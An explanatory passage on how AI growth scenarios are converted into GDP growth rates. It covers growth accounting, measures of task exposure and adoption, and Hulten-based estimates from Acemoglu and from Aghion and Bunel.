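# How AI scenarios are turned into GDP growth rates, and what they assume

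## Levels, growth rates and the economy without AI

An AI growth scenario describes what would happen to an economy's output if AI systems took over, or sped up, a given share of its work by a given date. Economists at universities, banks, international organisations and AI companies publish such scenarios, and most people who quote them give one figure, the annual percentage growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP). Unlike a forecast, a scenario includes no estimate of how likely its assumptions are, though the two often appear in the same chart.

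Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, lists some of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage point to annual growth over the next few years, while the investment firm ARK Invest finds 7 percent growth plausible. Epoch AI, which published *AI and explosive growth redux*, has a model in which growth may pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, tabulated fourteen published estimates of the extra growth from AI, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year.

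Some of the spread in estimates reflects real disagreement. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, turned five published visions of AI into paths for world GDP per person up to 2050. They conclude that estimates differ largely because AI researchers anticipate artificial general intelligence (a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can) and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models.

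The rest of the gap comes from comparing unlike quantities. The 0.07 in Cunningham's table is a ten-year average for productivity. The 30 is the total growth of the world economy by 2035 in Epoch AI's model, including growth that would have happened without AI.

### Output with AI and output without it

Real GDP is the value of all final goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for price changes. Economists count only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice, since the price of a loaf already includes the flour. If a country sells the same goods as last year at 5 percent higher prices, its real GDP has not grown.

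Economies grow without AI too, so isolating its effect requires assuming a no-AI path, the course GDP would otherwise have taken. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, assumes that US GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and measures how far GDP rises above that path in each scenario. Global growth without AI is probably slowing. The World Bank puts global potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, at 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s and 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and projects about 2.2 percent for this decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. If AI added 0.6 percentage points to that last figure, world growth would only return to its 2010s pace, and someone looking only at the published data could conclude that AI had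 done nothing.

Nobody can observe the path the economy would take without AI, and ordinary forecasts are a poor substitute because they already include some of AI's effect. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) projects potential US growth of about 2.1 percent a year to 2029 and 2.3 percent in the early 2030s, and attributes part of the rise to AI. Adding the gain from an AI scenario to the 2.3 percent would therefore count some of it twice. Current growth isn't a clean baseline either, because AI investment now contributes about 0.1 percentage point, net, to measured US growth, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026).

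### The growth-accounting identity

Most of the models behind these scenarios start from tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and the models treat production as a combination of tasks that either labour or capital performs. Capital here means machines, buildings and software, including the computers that run AI. To get from there to GDP growth, economists use an identity:

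output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. They serve as weights because, in a competitive market, each unit of an input is paid roughly what an extra unit would add to output. If workers receive 60 percent of income, 1 percent more labour adds about 0.6 percent to output. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Because it is a residual, it includes the effects of new technology and better management as well as measurement errors.

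In their no-AI path, Korinek and colleagues assume a labour share of 60 percent, TFP growth of 1 percent a year and labour force growth of 0.33 percent a year. Capital grows at 2 percent, the same rate as GDP. In the identity, TFP then contributes 1.0 percentage points to GDP growth, capital 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 and labour 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2, which add up to 2.0.

AI can affect any term of the identity. It can raise TFP by getting more output from the same people and machines, add capital as firms build data centres, and shrink the labour term if displaced workers stay idle for long. The weights may also shift. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, so the identity needs updated weights over time.

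Subtracting labour growth from both sides gives the growth of output per worker:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital per worker)

The last term is the contribution of capital deepening, or growth in capital per worker, which makes the gain in GDP differ from the gain in TFP. If TFP rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes, output rises by 1 percent. But a more productive economy attracts investment. If capital eventually grows by as much as output, output growth equals 1 plus 0.4 times itself, which is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 percent. Actual estimates fall around these two figures, depending on how fast capital responds.

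### From a level to a rate

Many studies of AI produce a level: by some year, GDP will stand so many percent above where it would have been. To turn a level gain G, reached after T years, into extra growth per year, take

extra growth per year ≈ ln(1 + G) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from compounding. If GDP starts at Y and grows at a continuous rate g without AI, it reaches Y × e^(gT) after T years. If AI adds x to the rate, it reaches Y × e^((g + x)T). The ratio of the two is e^(xT), and setting that equal to 1 + G and taking logarithms gives xT = ln(1 + G). The baseline rate g has dropped out, so the extra growth can be worked out without knowing how fast the economy would have grown anyway.

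In an interview in Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs publication, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, with a corresponding GDP gain of roughly 0.9 percent. The formula converts these gains to 0.07 and 0.09 points a year, the bottom of the published range. A 7 percent gain over ten years gives 0.68 points a year.

Dividing the percentage gain by the number of years gives nearly the same answer for gains this small, but it overstates the extra annual growth for large ones. If an economy is twice as large after ten years as it would otherwise have been, its growth was 6.9 points a year higher, whereas dividing 100% by ten gives 10.

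Since T is in the denominator, the same eventual gain adds less to annual growth the longer it takes to arrive. A 15 percent gain adds 1.4 points a year over ten years, 0.7 over twenty and just under 0.5 over thirty, so a growth rate shows the size of the gain only if the period is known.

### Starting from the level

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that this implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at 16.6 percent would make people a hundred times as rich as today.

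The formula above gives slightly lower figures, 4.6 and 15.4 percent, because a logarithm measures continuous growth. The everyday rate, which compounds once a year, is e^x − 1 for a log rate of x. The two rates are almost identical at 2 percent but differ by more than a percentage point at 15 percent.

Growth would also have to speed up from its current rate, and Moll and Imas point out that each slow year at the start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 would take 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten. A tenfold increase would take nearly 25 percent a year.

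Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on rates of 30 percent and beyond. Over 15 years, growth of 10 percent a year multiplies an economy by about 4, 15 percent by about 8, and 30 percent by 51. Korinek and colleagues note that US income per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that pace a tenfold rise takes about 116 years, while growth of 16.6 percent a year would achieve it in 15 years.

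A forecast that the economy will double implies a growth rate only if it includes a time period. Moll and Imas also quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and they read this as growth of 100 percent a year. Two doublings spread over the decade would need only about 15 percent a year.

Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline that "would already be massive". The arithmetic only partly supports them. They bet that most people would arrive at lower growth rates if asked about levels first, which may well be true, but it is a claim about psychology. O'Neill and colleagues make nearly the opposite claim, that people tend to extrapolate in straight lines and so underestimate anything that compounds. Someone who finds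 a tenfold rise absurd may be judging the economy well or may be bad at imagining exponentials. Thinking in levels does reveal when people hold two beliefs that cannot both be true, such as 15 percent growth from now on and a world in 2041 that looks a bit like this one. Moll and Imas themselves say that nothing in standard growth theory caps growth at single digits. They base their case against double-digit growth on how fast automation would have to spread and on who would buy the output.

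### Goldman Sachs's 7 percent and 1.5 points

The most quoted figures in this field come from the bank Goldman Sachs, and at first sight they contradict each other. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used a database of the tasks in more than 900 US occupations, judged that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could automate 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, and concluded that AI could do about a quarter of current US work. They assumed that 7 percent of workers would lose their jobs to AI, that most of these would find slightly less productive work elsewhere, and that a much larger group would keep their jobs and get more done.

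Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for ten years, on top of a recent average of 1.5 percent. The ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, not in a fixed year. Under different assumptions about AI's abilities, job losses and the speed of adoption, the estimate ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points. The central estimate for the world was 1.4 points. The bank also claimed that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent, or almost 7 trillion dollars. Its *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* gives the GDP and productivity growth figures in a single sentence.

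A gain of 7 percent over ten years works out to 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year. Extra growth of 1.4 points a year compounds to 15 percent over ten years, about twice as much.

The two figures measure different things. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and a gain in it adds to GDP only if people work the hours and have the equipment to work with. Kamel (2023), in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*, reported the bank's view that the direct effect is 7 percent but could be nearer 13 percent if very few workers are permanently displaced and the capital stock grows to match. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani named the same two conditions and put the long-run gain at up to 15 percent, equivalent to the full 1.4 points a year.

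The identity suggests why the direct effect might be about half. If AI lets each worker do 14 or 15 percent more but capital stays the same, output rises by that amount times the labour share. With a labour share between 50 and 60 percent, this comes to 7 to 9 percent. Hatzius and colleagues don't show how they get from the productivity figure to the GDP figure, so this is only a plausible reading.

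In the bank's 2024 publication by Nathan and Grimberg, Briggs estimated that AI would raise US productivity by 9 percent and GDP by 6.1 percent over the next decade, which may not be the same ten years as those following wide adoption. He and Kodnani also made a forecast, as opposed to an estimate of potential, in which AI adds only 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034. They gave a lower figure because their existing forecasts already included technological progress, so adding the whole AI gain would count some of it twice, and because underlying productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop.

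| Goldman Sachs figure | What it measures | Level gain over ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Labour productivity after wide adoption | about 15% | just under 1.5 points |
| World, 2023 | GDP, direct effect | 7% | 0.7 points |
| World, with workers re-employed and capital keeping pace | GDP | 13 to 15% | 1.2 to 1.4 points |
| United States, 2024 | GDP over the next decade | 6.1% | 0.6 points |
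| United States, forecast for 2034 | GDP growth beyond what the baseline already includes | not stated | 0.4 points |

The bank's more recent wording avoids this problem because it gives a change in level rather than a growth rate, so it needs no time period. *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, in Tom's Guide, quotes the bank's estimate that generative AI will raise the *level* of labour productivity in developed markets by around 15 percent "when fully adopted".

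### Several growth rates from one path

The same path of GDP can give very different growth rates, depending on when the measurement starts. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, US GDP rises from an index of 100 in 2024 to 149.3 at the start of 2030, compared with 112.7 without AI. Almost all of the acceleration comes late, so a later starting point gives a higher growth rate.

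| Period | Log growth, % a year | Compounded growth, % a year | Above the no-AI path, log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2030 (six years) | 6.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Mid-2026 to 2030 (three and a half years) | 9.6 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| The twelve months to 2030 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 13.4 |

Every figure in the table is correct. Korinek and colleagues emphasize the last period, when GDP growth rises "to 15 percent per year", and they state in a note that their growth rates are log changes. Their 15.4 percent is therefore the same rate that Moll and Imas call 16.6 percent, which makes people ten times as rich in 15 years. A planner who applied that rate from mid-2026 onward would expect the economy to be 71 percent larger by 2030, but in the scenario it is 40 percent larger.

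The same happens when the estimated effect is small. Cunningham summarises an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, in which AI raises US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by nearly 3 percent by 2055. This adds an average of 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in the first decade, with a peak of 0.2 points in 2032, and about 0.07 points a year over the next twenty years.

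### Where the numbers go wrong

The most common mistake is writing percent instead of percentage point, which can change the size of an increase by a factor of more than sixty. In its account of the 2023 Goldman Sachs study, the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer wrote that labour productivity growth "would expand 1.5% yearly". Taken literally, this means that growth would rise from 1.5 percent to 1.52 percent. The bank meant that it would rise to about 3 percent.

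People also confuse levels with growth. "Increase annual global GDP by 7%" means that each year's output would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. Readers can easily mistake this for 7 percent growth a year, which would nearly double the world economy in a decade. Economists and their editors make this mistake too. Nathan and Grimberg describe Acemoglu's 0.9 percent and Briggs's 6.1 percent as increases in "GDP growth", though both are cumulative gains in the level. Korinek and colleagues write in their abstract that GDP "rises by 8 percent" by 2030 in their middle scenario. Their results show GDP in 2030 8.3 percent above the no-AI path and 22 percent higher than in 2024.

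A temporary rise in growth can be mistaken for a permanent one. Cunningham summarises a 2023 study by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in which AI makes cognitive workers more productive, which raises output by 18 percent over ten years and then stops adding to growth. AI also speeds up innovation, which permanently adds one point to annual growth. Cunningham's table lists the study as adding 2.8 points to annual growth, the sum of 1.8 and 1.0, but that figure holds only for the first decade, after which the extra growth falls to one point. After ten years the productivity gain has added more to output, but after twenty years faster innovation has added 22 percent and overtaken it.

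GDP growth also differs from growth in GDP per person. In the no-AI path of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows at 2 percent but output per worker at only 1.67 percent, because the labour force grows as well. The difference hardly matters at 15 percent growth, but at low growth rates it can hide an AI effect entirely. Goldman Sachs's economists expect the US labour force to contribute about 0.3 percentage points to potential growth over the next few years, down from 0.8 since 2019. AI would have to add half a point a year just to keep GDP growth where it was, even though GDP per person would be growing faster.

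TFP gains are also sometimes reported as if they were GDP gains. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent for TFP and 0.9 percent for GDP are the same estimate in two units. Cunningham likewise lists two figures for a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The gap widens as the gains grow. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years, and found that GDP would end up almost 30 percent higher, or about 2.6 points a year. Cunningham's table gives the productivity figure for Acemoglu and the GDP figure for the Bank for International Settlements, so these two entries need converting before they can be compared, though they are in the same column.

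## What counts as automated work

Most AI growth scenarios start from the share of work that AI takes over, but "AI automates 30 percent of work" can mean at least four things. It may refer to work AI can do, work it could do for less than workers cost, work people use it for, or work it does without a person.

Suppose an economy pays its workers $100 for a day's work, and AI could do or speed up $50 worth of it. That share is the economy's exposure, whether or not anyone uses AI. On $20 worth of this work, AI would cost more than the workers once setup and checking are included, so using it would save money on only the other $30 worth. Firms adopt AI slowly and use it on $12 worth. On $9 worth of that, AI does the task in place of a worker, which is automation, and on $3 worth it makes a worker faster, which is augmentation. A headline about this economy could give 50, 30, 12 or 9 percent,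 depending on which share it reports.

The $50 is close to the upper figures in the best-known study of exposure. The other amounts match the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues for 2030, in which AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of those, and it works alone in three quarters of that use. Diffusion, the share of the work AI could do that people actually use it for, also depends on the starting point. It is 24 percent when measured against the $50 and 40 percent when measured against the $30.

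### Counting tasks, hours or pay

The share of work that AI has automated also depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or pay. A firm might employ a lawyer who earns $100 an hour and two warehouse workers who earn $25 each, all working 40 hours a week. A job database lists 15 tasks for lawyers and 15 for warehouse workers. If AI takes over three of the lawyer's tasks, which fill half her week, it has automated 10 percent of the tasks, 17 percent of the hours and 33 percent of the pay. If every firm were like this one and pay made up 60 percent of national income, the automated work would be 20 percent of GDP.

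A growth calculation needs the pay or GDP figure. Output per dollar of cost rises because the firm saves the $2,000 a week it spent on those hours, minus the cost of the AI. The number of tasks listed in the job description doesn't affect that saving. Korinek and colleagues therefore weight each task by its share of spending, which relies on the same competitive-market assumption as the growth-accounting identity.

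Weighting work by pay rather than by number of workers matters because AI is better at the kinds of work that pay well. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI cites a study by the economists Dingel and Neiman, who found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Korinek and colleagues put the share of work that AI affects today at 14 percent, which is an average of 22 percent in cognitive jobs and 1 percent in all others, weighted by number of workers. Weighting by pay would probably give a somewhat higher figure.

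### Work AI could do

Many studies take their exposure figures from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper written mostly by people who worked at OpenAI. It uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists about 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. A language model alone could do this for about 15 percent of tasks. With extra software, the share rose to 47 percent according to the human raters and 56 percent according to GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues prefer a middle measure of 31 to 35 percent, which gives half weight to tasks that need the extra software. Scenarios based on this study can therefore assume exposure of roughly 15, 33 or 50 percent.

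The ratings are rough. Few of the raters knew the jobs they were judging, and Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time on which tasks a language model could speed up by itself, but each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as exposed, and two raters picking 15 percent at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22. The ratings also date from early 2023, so they describe models far weaker than today's, and they don't distinguish between speeding up a worker and replacing one.

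In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested exposure more directly by having experienced workers grade what the models produced. They gave 41 models written examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks and asked the graders how a manager would rate each result. Across all models, 60 percent of the results were usable without edits, 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's and 27 percent were better. The best models improved from about 60 percent usable results on tasks of an hour and a half in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues had dropped tasks with an expected time saving of less than 10 percent, as estimated with GPT-4, so the overall 60 percent is a share of exposed work, not all work. Written examples also leave out much of what surrounds a task in a real job, such as finding the right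 file or knowing whom to ask.

Ratings of current models are of limited use for scenarios about future AI. Barnett uses remote work as a proxy, reasoning that AI without a robot body might eventually do whatever a person can do with a computer and an internet connection. He had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, and it classed 34 percent as remote. Few whole jobs qualify, since only 13 percent of occupations have five remote tasks at the top of their list. The proxy ignores skill, so running a company by video call and data entry both count as remote work. It also leaves out on-site tasks that AI could speed up without taking over. Because it counts every task equally, it probably understates remote work's share of pay, judging by Dingel and Neiman's figures.

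### Work AI could do at a profit

Even when AI can do a whole task, the cheapest choice for a firm is often to automate only part of it, as Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. AI systems become more accurate with more data and computing power, but each further gain costs more than the last, and going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. A firm does best to stop where a little more accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and to leave the rest of the work to people.

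Li and colleagues applied this to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in which workers inspect or recognise things by eye, asked 3,778 people who know the work how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building it with the wages it would save. For a single firm, automation was profitable for only about 11 percent of the pay that goes to these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. If one provider built a system for every firm with the same task, the development cost would be spread over more firms and the profitable share would rise sharply.

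The 11 percent does not carry over to language models, which firms can rent without developing anything, and Li and colleagues expect the share there to be considerably larger. The share can also rise over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make language models three times more efficient every year, so tasks can become profitable to automate even if AI gains no new abilities. Korinek and colleagues have no separate parameter for profitability, so their model counts tasks that AI could do but firms find too expensive to automate as low diffusion.

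### Work on which people use AI

Survey estimates of AI use vary widely depending on whom the surveys cover. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), which would include a factory that uses AI only for its advertising.

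This survey counts each firm once, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, puts adoption at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers report still higher use. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18 percent of firms with the 41 percent of workers who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who run that worker survey, report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the figure was 45 percent by May 2026.

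Neither figure is the share of work done with AI, because adopters don't use it for everything. Among firms with AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions. Bick and colleagues asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and for which of those they regularly used AI. They describe use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but only 3 percent of tasks have a usage rate above half, and none has a rate above 70 percent. The average usage rate per task is about 20 percent of workers, estimated from the midpoint of each band in their distribution.

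Exposure ratings predict only moderately well who these workers are, explaining between 7 and 44 percent of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the rating. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited computer skills. The survey probably misses some use, such as automatic writing suggestions that workers may not think of as AI.

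Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measure actual use, with records of conversations with the company's model, Claude. Their "observed exposure" counts a task if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related conversations. Tasks that Claude does outright get full weight, tasks on which it assists get half, and each occupation's score is an average weighted by the time its workers spend on each task. By the feasibility ratings, AI could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but observed exposure is only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. The average over all occupations is 14 percent, which Korinek and colleagues take as their starting point for mid-2026, although the data are from late 2025.

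The records cover one company's product, and software has to guess each user's job. Bick and colleagues think these guesses are often wrong. For example, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, a task assigned to occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Most people who edit text are doing it as part of other work, such as writing a legal brief or a research report. Bick and colleagues list Massenkoff and McCrory's study among those whose occupation figures are likely inaccurate for this reason.

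Korinek and colleagues then estimate diffusion, or how often people use AI on the tasks it affects. They set it at 10 percent, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. This is well below the 18 percent of firms that use AI in the Census data, because those firms use it on few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplying 14 percent by 10 percent gives 1.4 percent, the share of all work in which AI plays a part.

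That is a fourteenth of the 20 percent implied by the worker survey, but both could be roughly right. An analyst who uses AI for one report in fifteen may well say that she regularly uses it for writing reports. A growth calculation needs the share of work done with AI, since AI cannot save time on the reports she writes without it. No survey cited here measures that share directly. Putting 20 percent into a growth model as that share would make the current effect fourteen times as large.

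### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also classifies conversations by how people use the model. According to Korinek and colleagues, about half of the use of its chat product looks like automation, meaning the user delegates a task and Claude carries it out. The share is about three quarters for its programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Applying the lower share to the 1.4 percent gives about 0.7 percent of US work that AI does by itself.

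A delegated conversation isn't necessarily an automated task, though. A consultant may ask for a finished market summary, which looks like full automation, and then spend an hour correcting it. The grading by Mertens and colleagues is closer to the economic distinction because it separates results that are usable as they stand from results that a worker has to edit first. But it measures what models can do in a test, not what people let them do. Surveys can detect another form of automation, in which one person's AI replaces someone else's work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an August 2026 finding that one in five US workers give AI tasks they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

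In Korinek and colleagues' model, the productivity gain depends on how much work people do with AI and how much AI saves on each task, regardless of whether it automates the task or augments the person doing it. Automation mainly changes who receives the gain, because it moves income from workers to the owners of capital. A scenario with 90 percent automation and 10 percent augmentation may therefore have much the same growth as one with an even split, but very different wages.

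### How fast the share can rise

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest when about half of the possible users have adopted them, and then slowly again. Economists often describe this with the logistic function:

share using the technology at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − h)))

where k sets how steep the curve is and h is the date at which the share reaches one half. Two points are enough to fix the curve. Korinek and colleagues start from 10 percent in mid-2026 and assume 20, 40 or 60 percent by the start of 2030. In the fastest case diffusion passes one half in mid-2029, in the middle case in late 2030, and in the slowest not until about 2036. The three curves all pass through the same point in mid-2026, so the data so far cannot show which is right. Modellers look to earlier technologies instead. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact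 of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its timeline on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing, while Korinek and colleagues point out that AI has recently spread faster than their own scenarios assume and that older technologies spread much more slowly.

Automation as a whole has been slower still. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how quickly machines of all kinds have taken over tasks in the US economy since 1950. No official statistics record this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and mark which ones machines performed in each decade. They averaged the answers with equal weights. Equal weighting is correct in their model, where a task's importance enters through its productivity, but the resulting shares cannot be used directly in a calculation that needs shares of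 pay. In the private business sector, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 4.2 percent in the computer industry, the highest of the industries they studied.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. Using ChatGPT's figures, they find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true automation rate was half as high, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how consistent the answers are.

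The computer scientist Boaz Barak has worked out what would follow if AI broke completely with this history. He starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software tasks (in human working time) that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months, which Barak rounds to six. He then assumes that task lengths are heavy-tailed, so that the share of tasks taking a person longer than time T is proportional to 1/T. Each time the length AI can handle doubles, the share of tasks still beyond it therefore halves. If AI can do half of an industry's tasks today, it would be able to do three quarters in six months and 97 percent in two years.

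| Evidence or assumption | What it tracks | Time for the remaining share to halve | Time from half to 97 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, US private business since 1950 | Tasks that machines have not taken over | 41 years | 163 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry, 1987–2017 | The same | 16.5 years | 66 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Text-based tasks on which AI results are not usable | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 9 to 11 years |
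| Barak's thought experiment | Tasks too long for AI | 6 months | 2 years |

Barak says the argument is rough and that its assumption about task lengths is not really justified. The result is sensitive to that assumption. If the share of tasks longer than T were instead proportional to 1/√T, each halving of that share would take two doublings of T, and the two years would become four.

The argument also depends on AI succeeding at nearly every task below a certain length and failing at nearly every task above it. METR found something like this for software, but Mertens and colleagues found a much more gradual decline across ordinary text-based work, where making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. On their estimate, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than Barak assumes. But because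 length matters so little, each doubling raises the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, or roughly 9 points a year. Task length can therefore grow rapidly while the share of tasks that AI gets wrong falls much more slowly. These results cover text-based tasks and models up to the third quarter of 2025, and Mertens and colleagues regard a continuation of the trend as a fast scenario.

Barak's main caveat is that his argument is about abilities and ignores diffusion. AI might be able to do a large share of an industry's tasks and still not do them, for many practical reasons, although he adds that unused abilities could also come into use suddenly. His 97 percent is what this section calls exposure, while Jones and Tonetti estimate what machines actually took over, so both could be right. Suppose exposure in an industry rises from 50 to 97 percent in the two years from mid-2026,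 as he imagines, while diffusion rises from 10 to 24 percent, following the middle curve of Korinek and colleagues. The share of the industry's work that people do with AI or hand over to it would then rise from 5 to 23 percent.

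## Multiplying task savings into economy-wide productivity

How much AI raises an economy's output depends on the share of work people do with it, how much it saves on that work, and how savings in one place add to total output. Economists usually account for the last two with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Acemoglu's estimate of under 0.1 percentage points a year and another estimate ten times as high come from the same short formula, so they differ only because of the numbers put into it.

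### Hulten's theorem

Under Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises economy-wide productivity by the gain times that activity's share of GDP. Suppose an economy has 100 equally paid workers, ten of whom keep the books, and wages are the only cost. If AI cuts bookkeeping time by 10 percent, one worker can move to other jobs, and the economy produces about 1 percent more with the same people. This matches the theorem, since bookkeeping's 10 percent share of GDP times the 10 percent saving is 1 percent.

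GDP rises by the same amount whether the freed worker bakes bread or does extra bookkeeping. If customers had valued another hour of baking more than another hour of bookkeeping, employers would already have moved workers into baking, so the last hour of each is worth the same. An economist can therefore estimate the total gain from two numbers for each activity, its share of GDP and its saving, without knowing how easily one product replaces another. This works only if the change is small and the economy was already putting its workers and machines to their best use.

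### The four-factor formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI in a paper that he first circulated in 2024. His formula has four factors:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed work that AI can do at a profit × saving in labour cost × labour share

The labour share belongs in the formula because AI saves on wages, which are only part of what a task costs. The rest is spent on offices, equipment and software.

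In Acemoglu's estimate, $20 of every $100 of GDP comes from tasks exposed to AI. Firms can profitably use AI on 23 percent of that, or $4.60. Wages make up 53.5 percent of the $4.60, which is $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of those wages, or 66 cents. TFP therefore rises by 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different numbers. Of every $100 of GDP, they count $60 as exposed to AI and half of that, $30, as profitable. Wages are 57 percent of the $30, or $17.10, and AI saves 40 percent of those wages, or $6.84. TFP therefore rises by 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

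Aghion and Bunel's inputs multiply to slightly more than ten times Acemoglu's, although none is more than three times as large. Their exposed share is 3.0 times Acemoglu's, their profitable share 2.2 times, their saving per task 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. The exposed and profitable shares together account for a factor of 6.5. Trials of AI tools measure the saving per task, which accounts for a factor of only 1.5, so better trials would settle little of this disagreement.

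Aghion and Bunel also applied the formula to the lowest and highest published values they found for each input. AI adds 0.07 points a year with the lowest values and 1.24 with the highest. The 0.68 they call a median estimate depends on which value they chose from each range. Their exposure figure is near the top of a range from 18.5 to 68 percent, their profitable share is near the middle of a range from 23 to 80 percent, and their saving is at the top of a range from 27 to 40 percent. Using the midpoint of every range would give 0.43 points.

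### Where the inputs came from

Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, expressed as a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they involve. That study has no GDP figure, so Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar to the exposed share of work, which holds if exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries.

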